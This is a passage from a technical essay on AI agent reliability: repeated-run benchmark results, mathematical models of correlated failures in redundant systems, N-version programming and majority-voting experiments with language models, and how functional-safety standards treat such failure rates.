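The agent ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at temperature one, so the customer's wording changed from run to run. The pass^8 figure therefore reflects the agent's response to different phrasing as well as any variation in the agent's own behavior. This makes the test more realistic, since two real customers with the same problem won't write the same message.

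Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, used the OSWorld benchmark to study agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran one strong agent, based on GPT-5, ten times on each task. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so it solved about 42% on some attempts but not others.

To find out why repeated runs differed, the researchers set the temperature to zero on three smaller models and used software that gives the same result for any batch size. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. The Qwen model succeeded in 29.3% of single runs. If its runs had been identical, this figure would also have been 16.6%, so something outside the model, probably the desktop itself, must have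 varied.

The wording of the instructions mattered more. When the researchers rewrote each task to spell out what the benchmark's scoring program would check, the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of the apparently erratic behaviour therefore came from the agent choosing between reasonable readings of a vague instruction, only one of which counted as correct. Ordinary users also write vague instructions, but their tasks have no scoring program to guide a rewrite.

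The researchers also allowed up to five retries. The GPT-5 agent's share rose from 45.4% to 55.7% when it was told only that it had failed, and to 63.2% when it was also told what had gone wrong. These gains depended on the benchmark's scoring to detect each failure. A retailer with an equally good detector for live requests could use it to block wrongful refunds directly.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran two older models repeatedly on 20 tasks, adding rewordings and simulated technical faults. When the instructions contained rephrasings, distractions and corrections, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 95.0% to 88.8% for GPT-4o. In 160 runs, failures rose from about 5 to 19 for Gemini and from about 8 to 18 for GPT-4o. The size of the effect is uncertain because the runs all came from the same 20 tasks.

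Gupta also claims that single-run success overstates reliability by 20% to 40%, and advises anyone who sees a benchmark score of 90% to expect 70% to 80% in production. The data don't go that far. Each configuration had only two runs, and the largest gap between types of task was 87.5% for one run against 75% for two out of two. Those two figures also imply that the agent never failed both runs of a task, because

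pass@2 = 2 × (average success) − pass^2 = 1.75 − 0.75 = 1.

The failures in this small sample were thus entirely of the erratic kind, which a single retry would have fixed.

### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The best-known claim about repeated runs is the one by Rabanser and colleagues that reliability has lagged behind capability. Their 15 models came out between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys, with five runs per task. They score the outcome consistency of a task as

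(2 × share of successful runs − 1)²,

which is 1 if every run has the same outcome and close to 0 if the runs split almost evenly. The scores were low for all models. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

It seems well established that agents often fail at tasks they have solved before, since the studies of τ-bench and OSWorld both found this. It is less clear whether reliability has lagged behind capability, because that depends on how one measures them.

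Under the consistency formula, an agent that fails every run scores as well as one that never fails. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 90%, its true consistency is 0.64 both before and after, although its pass^5 rises from almost 0 to 0.59. The formula may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, since a small model that always fails the hard tasks gets a high consistency score on them. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

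Using only five runs also makes progress look smaller. A task with a true success probability of 0.5 should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average because of chance. A task with a probability of 0.9 should score 0.64 but averages 0.71. An improvement from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the score by 0.51 on average, instead of 0.64.

Outcome consistency also makes up only one ninth of the overall reliability score. Another two ninths reflect whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run, which a retailer may not care about if the decisions are right. Two more ninths reflect how well the agent copes with technical faults and changed data formats, where most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve.

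Reliability can also appear to improve faster than capability when it is measured by pass^k. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 60% to 80%, pass^5, the chance that all five runs succeed, rises from 8% to 33%. That is a gain of 25 points, compared with 20 for the average success rate. At lower success rates, pass^5 rises less than the average.

The choice of tasks also matters, as the difference between τ-bench and GAIA shows. GAIA tasks involve browsing the web, so some of the variation between runs may come from websites rather than the model. There are only 26 airline tasks, and if the variances were the same as the example agent's, running each task five times would leave a standard error of 4.4 points on average success, which could hide a modest trend. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent design for each benchmark, and acknowledge that other designs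 might give different results.

Temperature complicates the comparison between old and new models. The researchers set it to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer the setting, so they ran at their suppliers' defaults. None of the oldest models in the study is a reasoning model. If the defaults involve random sampling, the newer models faced a harder test, and the trend in consistency would look flatter than it is. This can't have been the dominant effect, since the reasoning models were still generally more reliable than the others. The researchers also warn that their results may overstate consistency, because an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy and would then be less consistent.

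Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that is right 100% of the time, but two models with the same lower average accuracy can differ as much as the erratic agent and the predictable one. That is a good reason to measure reliability separately, whether or not it has lagged.

"Capability", like "reliability", can be defined in more than one way. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on about 500 business tasks before and after further training by reinforcement learning. Average success rose in all five areas of business, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. The share of tasks that the model could solve at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, and the difference for five attempts was within the margin of error, but the estimates of pass^k went up. Reliability therefore improved, and capability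 improved too if it means average success, but not if it means being able to solve a task at all.

After the training, the success rate rose on 45 of the 98 retail tasks, fell on 16 and stayed the same on 37, although only 10 of the changes were too large to attribute to chance. A retailer whose requests resembled the tasks that truly got worse would see more failures after such an update, even though the average success rate rose.

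## Why redundant models fail together

Suppose the retailer adds a second assistant, from a different supplier, and pays a refund only if both approve it. Each assistant wrongly approves one request in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail on

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of requests, and ten wrongful refunds a day become one every hundred days.

This calculation assumes that the second assistant is no more likely to fail on requests the first gets wrong than on any others. If it fails on half of them, the pair makes five wrongful refunds a day. Buying the assistants from separate suppliers doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds. Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that even systems built entirely separately will usually fail on the same request more often than the multiplication predicts.

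### The Eckhardt–Lee model

The model uses a population of all the systems that a development process might have produced. The difficulty function, d(x), is the probability that a system drawn at random from this population fails on demand x. If 30% of the possible refund assistants would wrongly grant a particular request, that request has a difficulty of 0.3.

1. One random system fails on a random demand with probability E[d], the average difficulty over the operational profile.
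2. Two systems drawn independently both fail on a given demand x with probability d(x)².
3. Nobody knows which demand will come next, so the chance that both fail is the average of d(x)² over the profile, E[d²].
4. The variance of d is E[d²] − E[d]², and therefore

chance that both fail = E[d]² + Var(d).

The chance that both systems fail is E[d]² + Var(d), where d is each system's chance of failing on a given request. Multiplying the two failure rates gives only E[d]², which is too low unless every request is equally difficult. If the first system has failed, the chance that the second also fails is E[d] + Var(d)/E[d]. This is higher than E[d] because the first failure suggests that the request was hard.

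Suppose a request's difficulty d, the probability that an assistant fails on it, is 0.5 for 1% of requests and zero for the rest. At 10,000 requests a day, one assistant fails on 0.5% of them, or 50 a day. If two assistants failed independently, they would fail together on 0.0025% of requests, or one every four days. Because the same requests are difficult for both, they actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%, or 25 a day, which is a hundred times more. If every request had a difficulty of 0.005 instead, one assistant would still fail on 0.5% of requests, but the 0.0025% figure for joint failures would be correct.

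These results are averages over all possible pairs, but the retailer has only one. If each assistant fails on its own random half of the hard requests, nearly every pair fails together on about 0.25% of all requests. If instead half of the possible assistants fail on every hard request and the other half on none, a quarter of pairs fail together on the full 1%, and the rest never fail together. For this reason, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) warns that the model can't support strong claims about a particular system.

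Eckhardt and Lee assumed programs that always give the same result for the same input. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) applies similar mathematics to hardware components that may fail today and work tomorrow in the same conditions. This also suits language models, whose results can vary in the same way. The difficulty is then an average over runs as well as systems, and the formula stays the same. Running one model twice is, on average, no better than running two models from the population, and usually worse, because both runs share that model's weaknesses.

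### Majority votes

With three assistants, the retailer can follow the majority. On a request of difficulty d, at least two of the three fail with probability

3d²(1 − d) + d³ = 3d² − 2d³.

Larger votes have similar formulas, and their effect depends on whether d is above or below one half.

| Difficulty of the request | One system fails | Vote of three fails | Vote of five fails | Vote of very many fails |
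|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | almost never |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | almost always |

In the earlier example, every failure comes from requests of difficulty 0.5. A vote of three therefore fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of requests, as often as one assistant, and adding more assistants doesn't help. If most systems would get a request wrong, voting makes failure more likely.

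Voting does help when no request is very difficult, but less than it would if programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical case in which about 99% of inputs have zero difficulty and the hardest have a difficulty of 0.1. A single program fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but in the model it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

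A vote can also fail more often than its best member, even if failures are independent. Suppose one assistant fails on 0.1% of requests and the other two on 5% each. The two weak assistants outvote the strong one on up to 0.25% of requests, and the vote fails on about 0.26%, so the retailer would do better to use the strong assistant alone.

### Different development processes

Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by letting each system come from a different development process. The processes might use different programming languages or testing methods, and each has its own difficulty function. On a given demand, both systems fail with probability d_A(x) · d_B(x). Averaging over demands gives

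chance that both fail = E[d_A] · E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B).

The covariance is positive if requests that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance means that the two processes fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the two functions are identical, the covariance becomes the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee formula.

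Suppose each of two assistants has a difficulty, or probability of failure, of 0.5 on 1% of requests and zero on the rest. If their hard requests don't overlap, the assistants never fail together. If half of each assistant's hard requests are also hard for the other, both fail on 0.125% of requests, fifty times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent. For them to fail together less often than independence predicts, less than 1% of each assistant's hard requests must be hard for the other. Of the 100 hard requests each assistant receives a day, fewer than one, on average, can be hard for both.

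In the model, different difficulty functions therefore allow failures to be negatively correlated but don't guarantee it. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) goes too far in concluding that they will be. The paper also points out that deep learning developers don't make the relevant design choices explicitly, because those choices result from the architecture, data and optimisation method. A supplier can choose different training data, but can't easily control which requests its AI is likely to get wrong.

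Two refund assistants might have a negative covariance if they were given different evidence. One could see only the customer's messages and photos, and the other only the order and courier records. Vague messages would make errors more likely for the first assistant, and missing records would do the same for the second. The covariance would be negative if vague messages and missing records occurred together less often than they would by chance.

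In practice, AI models often have too much in common to fail independently. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, note that agents built on different models typically share a prompt template and a source of evidence, and that their training data overlaps. If the retailer's prompt leaves out the rule on gift cards, gift-card requests become harder for every model given that prompt.

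Shared methods can also make redundant models fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If suppliers tune their models on the same benchmarks, the remaining failures may mostly be ones the benchmarks miss. In 2001, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation between versions' failures in a real application.

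Diversity can also make a majority vote fail more often than a single assistant. Suppose there are three hard classes of request, each 1% of the total. Assistant A always fails on classes 1 and 2, B on 2 and 3, and C on 1 and 3. Each assistant alone fails on 2% of requests. A pair that must agree fails on 1%. But on each hard request, two of the three assistants fail, so a majority vote fails on 3%.

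### Shared causes and the voter

Engineers often use a simpler model with one number, the beta-factor. This is the probability that, when one system fails, the others also fail because of a common cause. For two systems that each fail with probability p,

chance that both fail ≈ β · p + [(1 − β) · p]².

Littlewood cites values of β between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware. With p = 0.001, these values imply that joint failure is roughly 70 to 400 times more frequent than it would be if the failures were independent.

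β, the fraction of an assistant's failures that come from a shared cause, may not stay constant as systems improve. Suppose each assistant's failure rate p is 0.001 and β is 0.1, so a shared cause makes both assistants fail once in 10,000 requests. If the suppliers halve each assistant's failure rate by fixing only unshared faults, the shared failures remain and β doubles to 0.2. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether this happens.

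The beta-factor and Eckhardt–Lee models also differ in how much an extra system reduces the joint failure rate. In the example where d is 0.5 on 1% of requests, both models can give a joint failure rate of 0.25% for two assistants. If the retailer adds a third and requires all three to approve, the Eckhardt–Lee figure halves to 0.125%, because the third assistant has an even chance of getting a hard request right. The beta-factor figure stays at about 0.25%, because in that model a shared cause makes every assistant fail at once.

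Tunctürk and colleagues adapt the idea to agents of unequal quality by treating a fraction of the best agent's failure probability as common to all the agents. If that fraction is 1, a vote cannot be more reliable than the best agent.

They also allow the voter to fail. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a perfect voter, but a program that reads assistants' written answers might take "yes, if the parcel is unopened" as an approval. If the voter fails with probability v,

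chance that the system fails = v + (1 − v) × (chance that a majority of the agents fail).

The system's failure rate is never lower than the voter's own failure rate, v, however many agents vote. Suppose three assistants each fail on 0.1% of requests, a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, and the voter fails on 0.05% of requests. A majority of the assistants then fails on about 0.01% of requests, so the whole system fails on about 0.06%, mostly because of the voter.

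### Answering, programming and checking

The three assistants can also fail together because of an earlier error. If another model first summarises the customer's messages and wrongly records that the parcel arrived last week, all three assistants work from the wrong date. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that copies of the final agent cannot mask an error that they all receive.

Language models can also write redundant programs, which then make decisions without the models. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) used 14 models to generate programs in four programming languages, requesting 100 programs for each combination of settings. This is close to the population Eckhardt and Lee imagined, because researchers can draw hundreds of programs from the same process. They can then estimate how difficult each input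 is by counting the programs that fail on it. The estimate applies to those models, prompts and settings.

When one model checks another's decision, the chance of a wrongful refund is

chance that the assistant fails × chance that the checker misses that failure.

The second factor must be estimated from the assistant's own failures, which may be harder to catch than planted ones. If the checker also reads the assistant's explanation, a persuasive but mistaken explanation may mislead it, so the assistant's and checker's failures are not independent even on a given request. The earlier argument for a simple checking program avoids this problem because it relies on the probability that the program has no faults.

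### A population of a few commercial models

Both the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller formulas assume that the systems are independent draws from one population or from two. A retailer's choice among a handful of commercial models doesn't meet that assumption. The suppliers use overlapping data and similar methods, so one model's failure on a request can make another's more likely even after allowing for how hard the request is. In the example where d is 0.5 on 1% of requests, two models that always failed on the same requests would fail together on 0.5% of requests, twice the Eckhardt–Lee figure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write that even advocates of diversity might consider independence on each given demand an unrealisable ideal.

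A few models are also too small a sample to estimate a request's difficulty. Even if three models all handle a request correctly, its difficulty could be as high as 0.63 at 95% confidence. The formulas explain why failures coincide, but the retailer has to measure how often its own pair fails together.

Separate results for each class of request can show when a claim is too optimistic. Suppose both assistants fail on 0.0002 of routine requests and 0.01 of unusual ones, which make up 5% of the total. Multiplying their overall failure rates predicts a joint failure rate of about 0.5 in a million. Multiplying within each class and then averaging gives

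0.95 × 0.0002² + 0.05 × 0.01² ≈ 0.000005,

or about five in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini suggest that regulators treat this figure as a limit and accept no lower claim, since difficulty probably varies within each class too.

The retailer can't find coincident failures by looking for disagreements, because two assistants that both wrongly approve a refund agree with each other. Somebody has to check the requests that both approve. Testing the pair directly for a failure rate of one in a million takes three million clean requests, the same number as for a single assistant.

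## How much redundancy has helped in experiments

Researchers studying N-version programming have measured joint failures directly since the 1980s, mostly with small programs that a computer can test millions of times. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. The original argument for this method assumed that the programs would fail independently.

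### Student programs and coding agents

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from a trusted reference program's.

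Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on 702 cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. About half of the faults they found involved more than one program. For example, several conditions depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. This is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

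Knight and Leveson pointed out that their result did not make N-version programming useless. Their paper lists how many programs failed on each of the 1,255 cases. Those counts imply that a vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 cases in a million, assuming two wrong programs always outvote a right one. That failure rate is 19 times lower than the average single program's. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one case in a million, a rate more than 600 times lower than the average single program's.

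Some later accounts of the experiment are inaccurate. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed their work. A recent paper reports that 24 programs failed, but the original table lists 21.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) carefully repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It combined five agent products and 23 models with three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance cases. In a million further cases, two or more of these programs failed together on 429, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Yet the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three, taken over all 17,296 possible triples.

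Both findings hold because the programs had two very different kinds of failure. One program failed on 10,469 cases that the others handled correctly, so any two of them could outvote it. The published totals also exactly match a pattern in which 18 other programs all failed on the same 419 cases and two more both failed on another ten. In that pattern, about 31% of triples contain at least two of the 18 programs and so fail on all 419 cases, while most other triples never fail.

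The shared fault was a mistake in geometry. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than the smallest one if the triangle is obtuse. Using different programming languages did little to prevent this. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases.

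Most of the benefit of voting came from outvoting the one bad program. Without that program, the average single program would fail on 173 cases and the average triple on about 136, which is only a fifth fewer. Ordinary testing could have removed the bad program with much less effort. It failed on about 1% of cases, so another 300 acceptance cases would have had about a 96% chance of exposing it. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results do show that voting protects against an unusually bad program, but they are much weaker evidence that it helps when all the programs are good.

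### Which differences between programs helped

Two studies from July 2026 compared ways of making programs fail on different inputs. Almeida and colleagues varied the model, its temperature and the programming language on three exercises. They also used thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were common. They considered pairs that fail only if both programs fail, and calculated

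improvement ratio = average failure rate of one program ÷ average failure rate of a pair.

If programs fail independently at rate p, the ratio is 1/p, which is 100,000 at an average rate of one failure in 100,000. On one exercise about factorials, the actual ratio at that rate was 119 for two model-written programs, 212 for two human-written programs and 407 for one of each.

Mixing languages also helped. On another exercise, at an average rate of one failure in 20,000, pairing a model's C++ program with a Java program gave a ratio of about 44,000, compared with about 4,800 for pairs drawn from all the model-written programs. Temperature had a modest effect. In the full pools of programs, the ratio rose with temperature on two exercises, but reached only 3.5 and 4.7 at the highest setting. Higher temperatures also produced fewer usable programs and made no difference to pairs of one human-written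 and one model-written program.

A ratio in the thousands can overstate how much redundancy helps. Suppose one program in 1,000 is faulty, and all the faulty ones fail on the same inputs. Only one random pair in a million then consists of two faulty programs, so the ratio is 1,000. But a designer who picked two faulty programs would gain nothing from the second. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining fault can inflate the ratio when failures are very rare. They also obtained a ratio of over 2.9 million by pairing human-written programs with programs written by smaller open models, but they attribute almost all of the pairs' reliability to the human-written ones.

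In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) fixed the temperature and varied the model, language and prompt on 224 contest problems. They asked only for a program in one prompt, for step-by-step reasoning in another, and for an unconventional solution in a third. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. On average, single programs were correct 88% of the time, votes of three 90% and votes of five 91%. Votes of three achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and votes of five 44%.

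Mixing models helped most. When three programs voted, programs from the same model achieved 27% of the possible gain, and programs from different models achieved 44%. Mixing languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts raised it from 41% to 44%. A retailer that gives one model three different sets of instructions can therefore expect little from the vote. But no combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair was correct 97% of the time, and its better model alone was correct 98% of the time.

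These percentages depend on the definition of independence. Nogueira and colleagues assumed that, without correlation, every test would be equally likely to cause a failure. Part of the shortfall may therefore reflect tests that are hard for everyone, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. The team partly allowed for this by analysing extreme inputs separately, and found that failures coincided even more on those inputs.

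The studies differ on how much changing the programming language helps, probably because the programs had different kinds of faults. Rewriting the same method in Python can remove an integer overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the space a program reserves for it, but it won't fix a method that calculates the wrong circle.

### Models that answer questions

The refund assistant makes each decision itself, so experiments in which models answer questions are closer to its case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from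 the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and architectures.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the rise. If two models give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, they count as making the same error, and such questions make up a larger share of the recorded errors of more accurate models. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong. For a decision with only two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a refund, two wrong decisions always agree, so only the frequency of joint errors matters.

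Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each and compared their majority vote with their individual answers. The average model was right on about 75% of the questions, the majority vote on 84.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. The vote would have been right on about 98% if the models had made their errors independently, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

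Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models. The researchers conclude that it does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the researchers take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of questions. A user would also need to know which model was right to make use of its answer.

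When numerical estimates are combined, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models and measured errors on a logarithmic scale. They split each model's error on a question into the average error, which all its answers to that question share, and the variation between those answers.

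The shared part accounted for a median of 91% of the variance in the errors. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced its error by only 1.7% in the median case. If the answers had been unbiased on every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Once the researchers controlled for the question and the version of the prompt, the answers within a team were uncorrelated, which is very close to what Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

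Letting the copies debate reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so an observer might have mistaken their agreement for a sign of accuracy. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model. None of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

### Reading chemical hazard statements

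Tunctürk and colleagues studied a system that finds a chemical's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns the official hazard statements listed there. They tested its last step, in which a model reads an image of the page, using three models and a vote on each statement. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the statements on the official record. They ran each model ten times on each of nine substances, and lost three of the 270 runs to server errors.

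No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. On the seven with several statements, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 7 of 69 runs, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on 30 of 70. The vote failed once.

The researchers then calculated a range for each failure rate, assuming that 20% of future substances would have one statement and 80% would have several. The ranges reflect different prior beliefs but not sampling error.

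| Configuration | Range for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models' separate results | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from its own recorded results | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote was clearly better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini. Its calculated range assumes that the program combining the answers fails on 0.1% of substances. If the program fails on 5%, the range rises to 8.3–10.8%, which removes most of the vote's advantage over the middle model.

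Common causes of failure seemed to matter much less. When the researchers raised the shared fraction from zero to one, with a perfect voter, the top of the range rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. But they defined this fraction as a share of the best model's failures, and the best model hardly ever failed. The calculation therefore omits the most obvious danger to this vote, which is that Gemini and Qwen might fail on the same substances and outvote GPT-5-mini.

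The vote's low failure count depended on Gemini and Qwen failing on different substances. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen failed on three of the seven. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, there was a three in seven chance that Gemini's substance would be one of Qwen's three. The vote would then have failed at least seven times instead of once. Ten runs per substance provide almost no information about how often such an overlap occurs.

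Tunctürk and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each substance counted once. The range became 0.4% to 33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 40.7% for the vote as calculated from the separate models. These ranges overlap too much to tell whether the vote is better or worse than the best model. The researchers also picked the nine substances for convenience, so even these wide ranges may not apply to the substances users would look up.

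### What a designer can claim

In each of these experiments that used a majority vote, the vote did better than the average system but no better than the best one. The table gives the failure rates, including those calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment | Average single system | Vote | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 student programs | 702 per million | 37 per million (three voters) | 0 |
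| 48 programs by coding agents | 387 per million | 131 per million (three voters) | 0 |
| 224 contest problems | 12% | 9% (five voters) | 2% |
| Colombian law | 25% | 16% (fifteen voters) | 9.5% |
| Chemical hazard statements | 14% | 1% (three voters) | 0 |

The comparison slightly favors the best single system over the vote, because the researchers identified that system from the same tests. A designer has to choose before launch, and a vote gives some protection against a bad choice. But a designer who has tested the candidates well enough to know which is best will often do better using that one alone.

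The improvement over the average system ranges from 1.3 to 19 times, so the retailer can't take a standard figure from these studies. It also can't assume that failures are independent, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

If a retailer requires two assistants to approve every refund but hasn't measured how often both assistants fail together, it can claim only that the pair makes wrongful refunds no more often than the better assistant does, because every failure of the pair is also a failure of each assistant. The retailer can also add up the two assistants' clean tests, as described earlier. Requiring two approvals means the pair will wrongly refuse more customers, since either assistant can block a refund.

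The guarantee is weaker for a majority vote. A vote of three can fail up to one and a half times as often as each of its members, as in the earlier example with three hard classes of request.

To claim more, the retailer has to run both assistants on the same requests and record the result of each request, since separate totals don't reveal overlaps. It can also start from known failures. Suppose staff have checked 60,000 of the first assistant's decisions and found 60 wrongful refunds, and the second assistant refuses all 60. By the rule of three, the second assistant wrongly approves at most about 5% of the requests that the first gets wrong. Taking the first assistant's failure rate as 0.001, the bound for the pair is

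0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005.

Testing the pair on 60,000 requests and finding no joint failure would give the same bound. So starting from known failures doesn't reduce the number of decisions staff must check, but it lets the retailer use decisions staff have already checked and run the second assistant on only 60 requests.

Strong dependence is much easier to detect. If the second assistant fails on half of the requests that the first gets wrong, it has only a 3% chance of refusing all of the first five requests tested. But the known failures need to have different causes. Sixty wrongful refunds that all involve gift cards may show only whether the second assistant has the same gift-card fault.

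## How engineering standards state and accept such claims

Functional-safety standards cover equipment that people rely on to keep a machine or plant safe. Before that equipment contained computers, its failures usually came from parts that broke or wore out. Engineers could, for example, test many identical relays, count the failures and state a failure rate for the next relay. The standards still treat random hardware failures this way.

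If a program closes the wrong valve, every copy will do the same in the same circumstances. Installing a fresh copy won't help, because software doesn't wear out. The standards call this a systematic failure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reprints the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, defines it as a failure with a deterministic link to a cause that only a change to the design, manufacture, procedures or documentation can eliminate.

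For systematic failures, the standards mostly prescribe methods instead of rates. *IEC 61508* gives each safety integrity level a numerical band, but *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that these targets apply only to random hardware faults and that all software faults count as systematic. Software developers instead use more rigorous techniques as the level rises, though the same paper points out that the standards have no metric for how well those techniques work. A program can therefore be labeled "level 3" because of how carefully people built it, without anybody having measured how often it fails.

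### Where a trained model's errors belong

The gift-card fault fits the definition of a systematic failure because every copy of the assistant wrongly grants every such request, and only a change to the model or its instructions will stop it. The erratic assistant is harder to classify. It fails on one in fifty runs of the same troublesome request, which looks random, but replacing the server won't fix it, though it would fix a fault caused by a bad memory chip.

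Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that many machine-learning models are statistical models, so their errors should count toward the limit on dangerous random failures. Suppose a system uses a trained model to detect gas leaks and close a valve, and the system may fail on at most 1 in 100 leaks. If the hardware fails on 2 in 1,000 leaks, the model may fail on at most 8 in 1,000. By the rule of three, engineers need about 375 tests without a failure to support that figure.

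This includes the model's errors in the safety calculation, but the model's failure rate is harder to reuse at another site than a valve's. A valve's rate depends on conditions such as heat and dirt, which engineers can often specify. An AI model's rate depends on the mix of demands it receives, so each site would need its own figure. Because of the gift-card fault, the same assistant had a failure rate a hundred times higher at a second retailer.

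ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the specification ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in cars, adds a third category, "output insufficiencies", to systematic errors and random hardware errors. On a natural reading, if a retailer left the gift-card rule out of the prompt, that would be a systematic error, while an assistant's misjudging a scuffed shoe despite the right instructions would be an output insufficiency.

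The category affects what evidence an assessor asks for, but not whether a failure rate exists. Even a fully deterministic fault causes failures at some rate when the inputs vary. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that many trained AI systems are deterministic but that engineers typically describe their performance statistically. It allows a confidence interval on the error rate if the test data are similar enough to the data in use.

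### The conditions on statistical testing

*IEC 61508* recommends statistical testing as well as prescribed methods. For systems that act only on rare demands, Bishop and Povyakalo report five conditions:

1. The test data have the same distribution as demands in operation.
2. Test runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failures.
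4. There are more than 100 test cases.
5. No test case fails.

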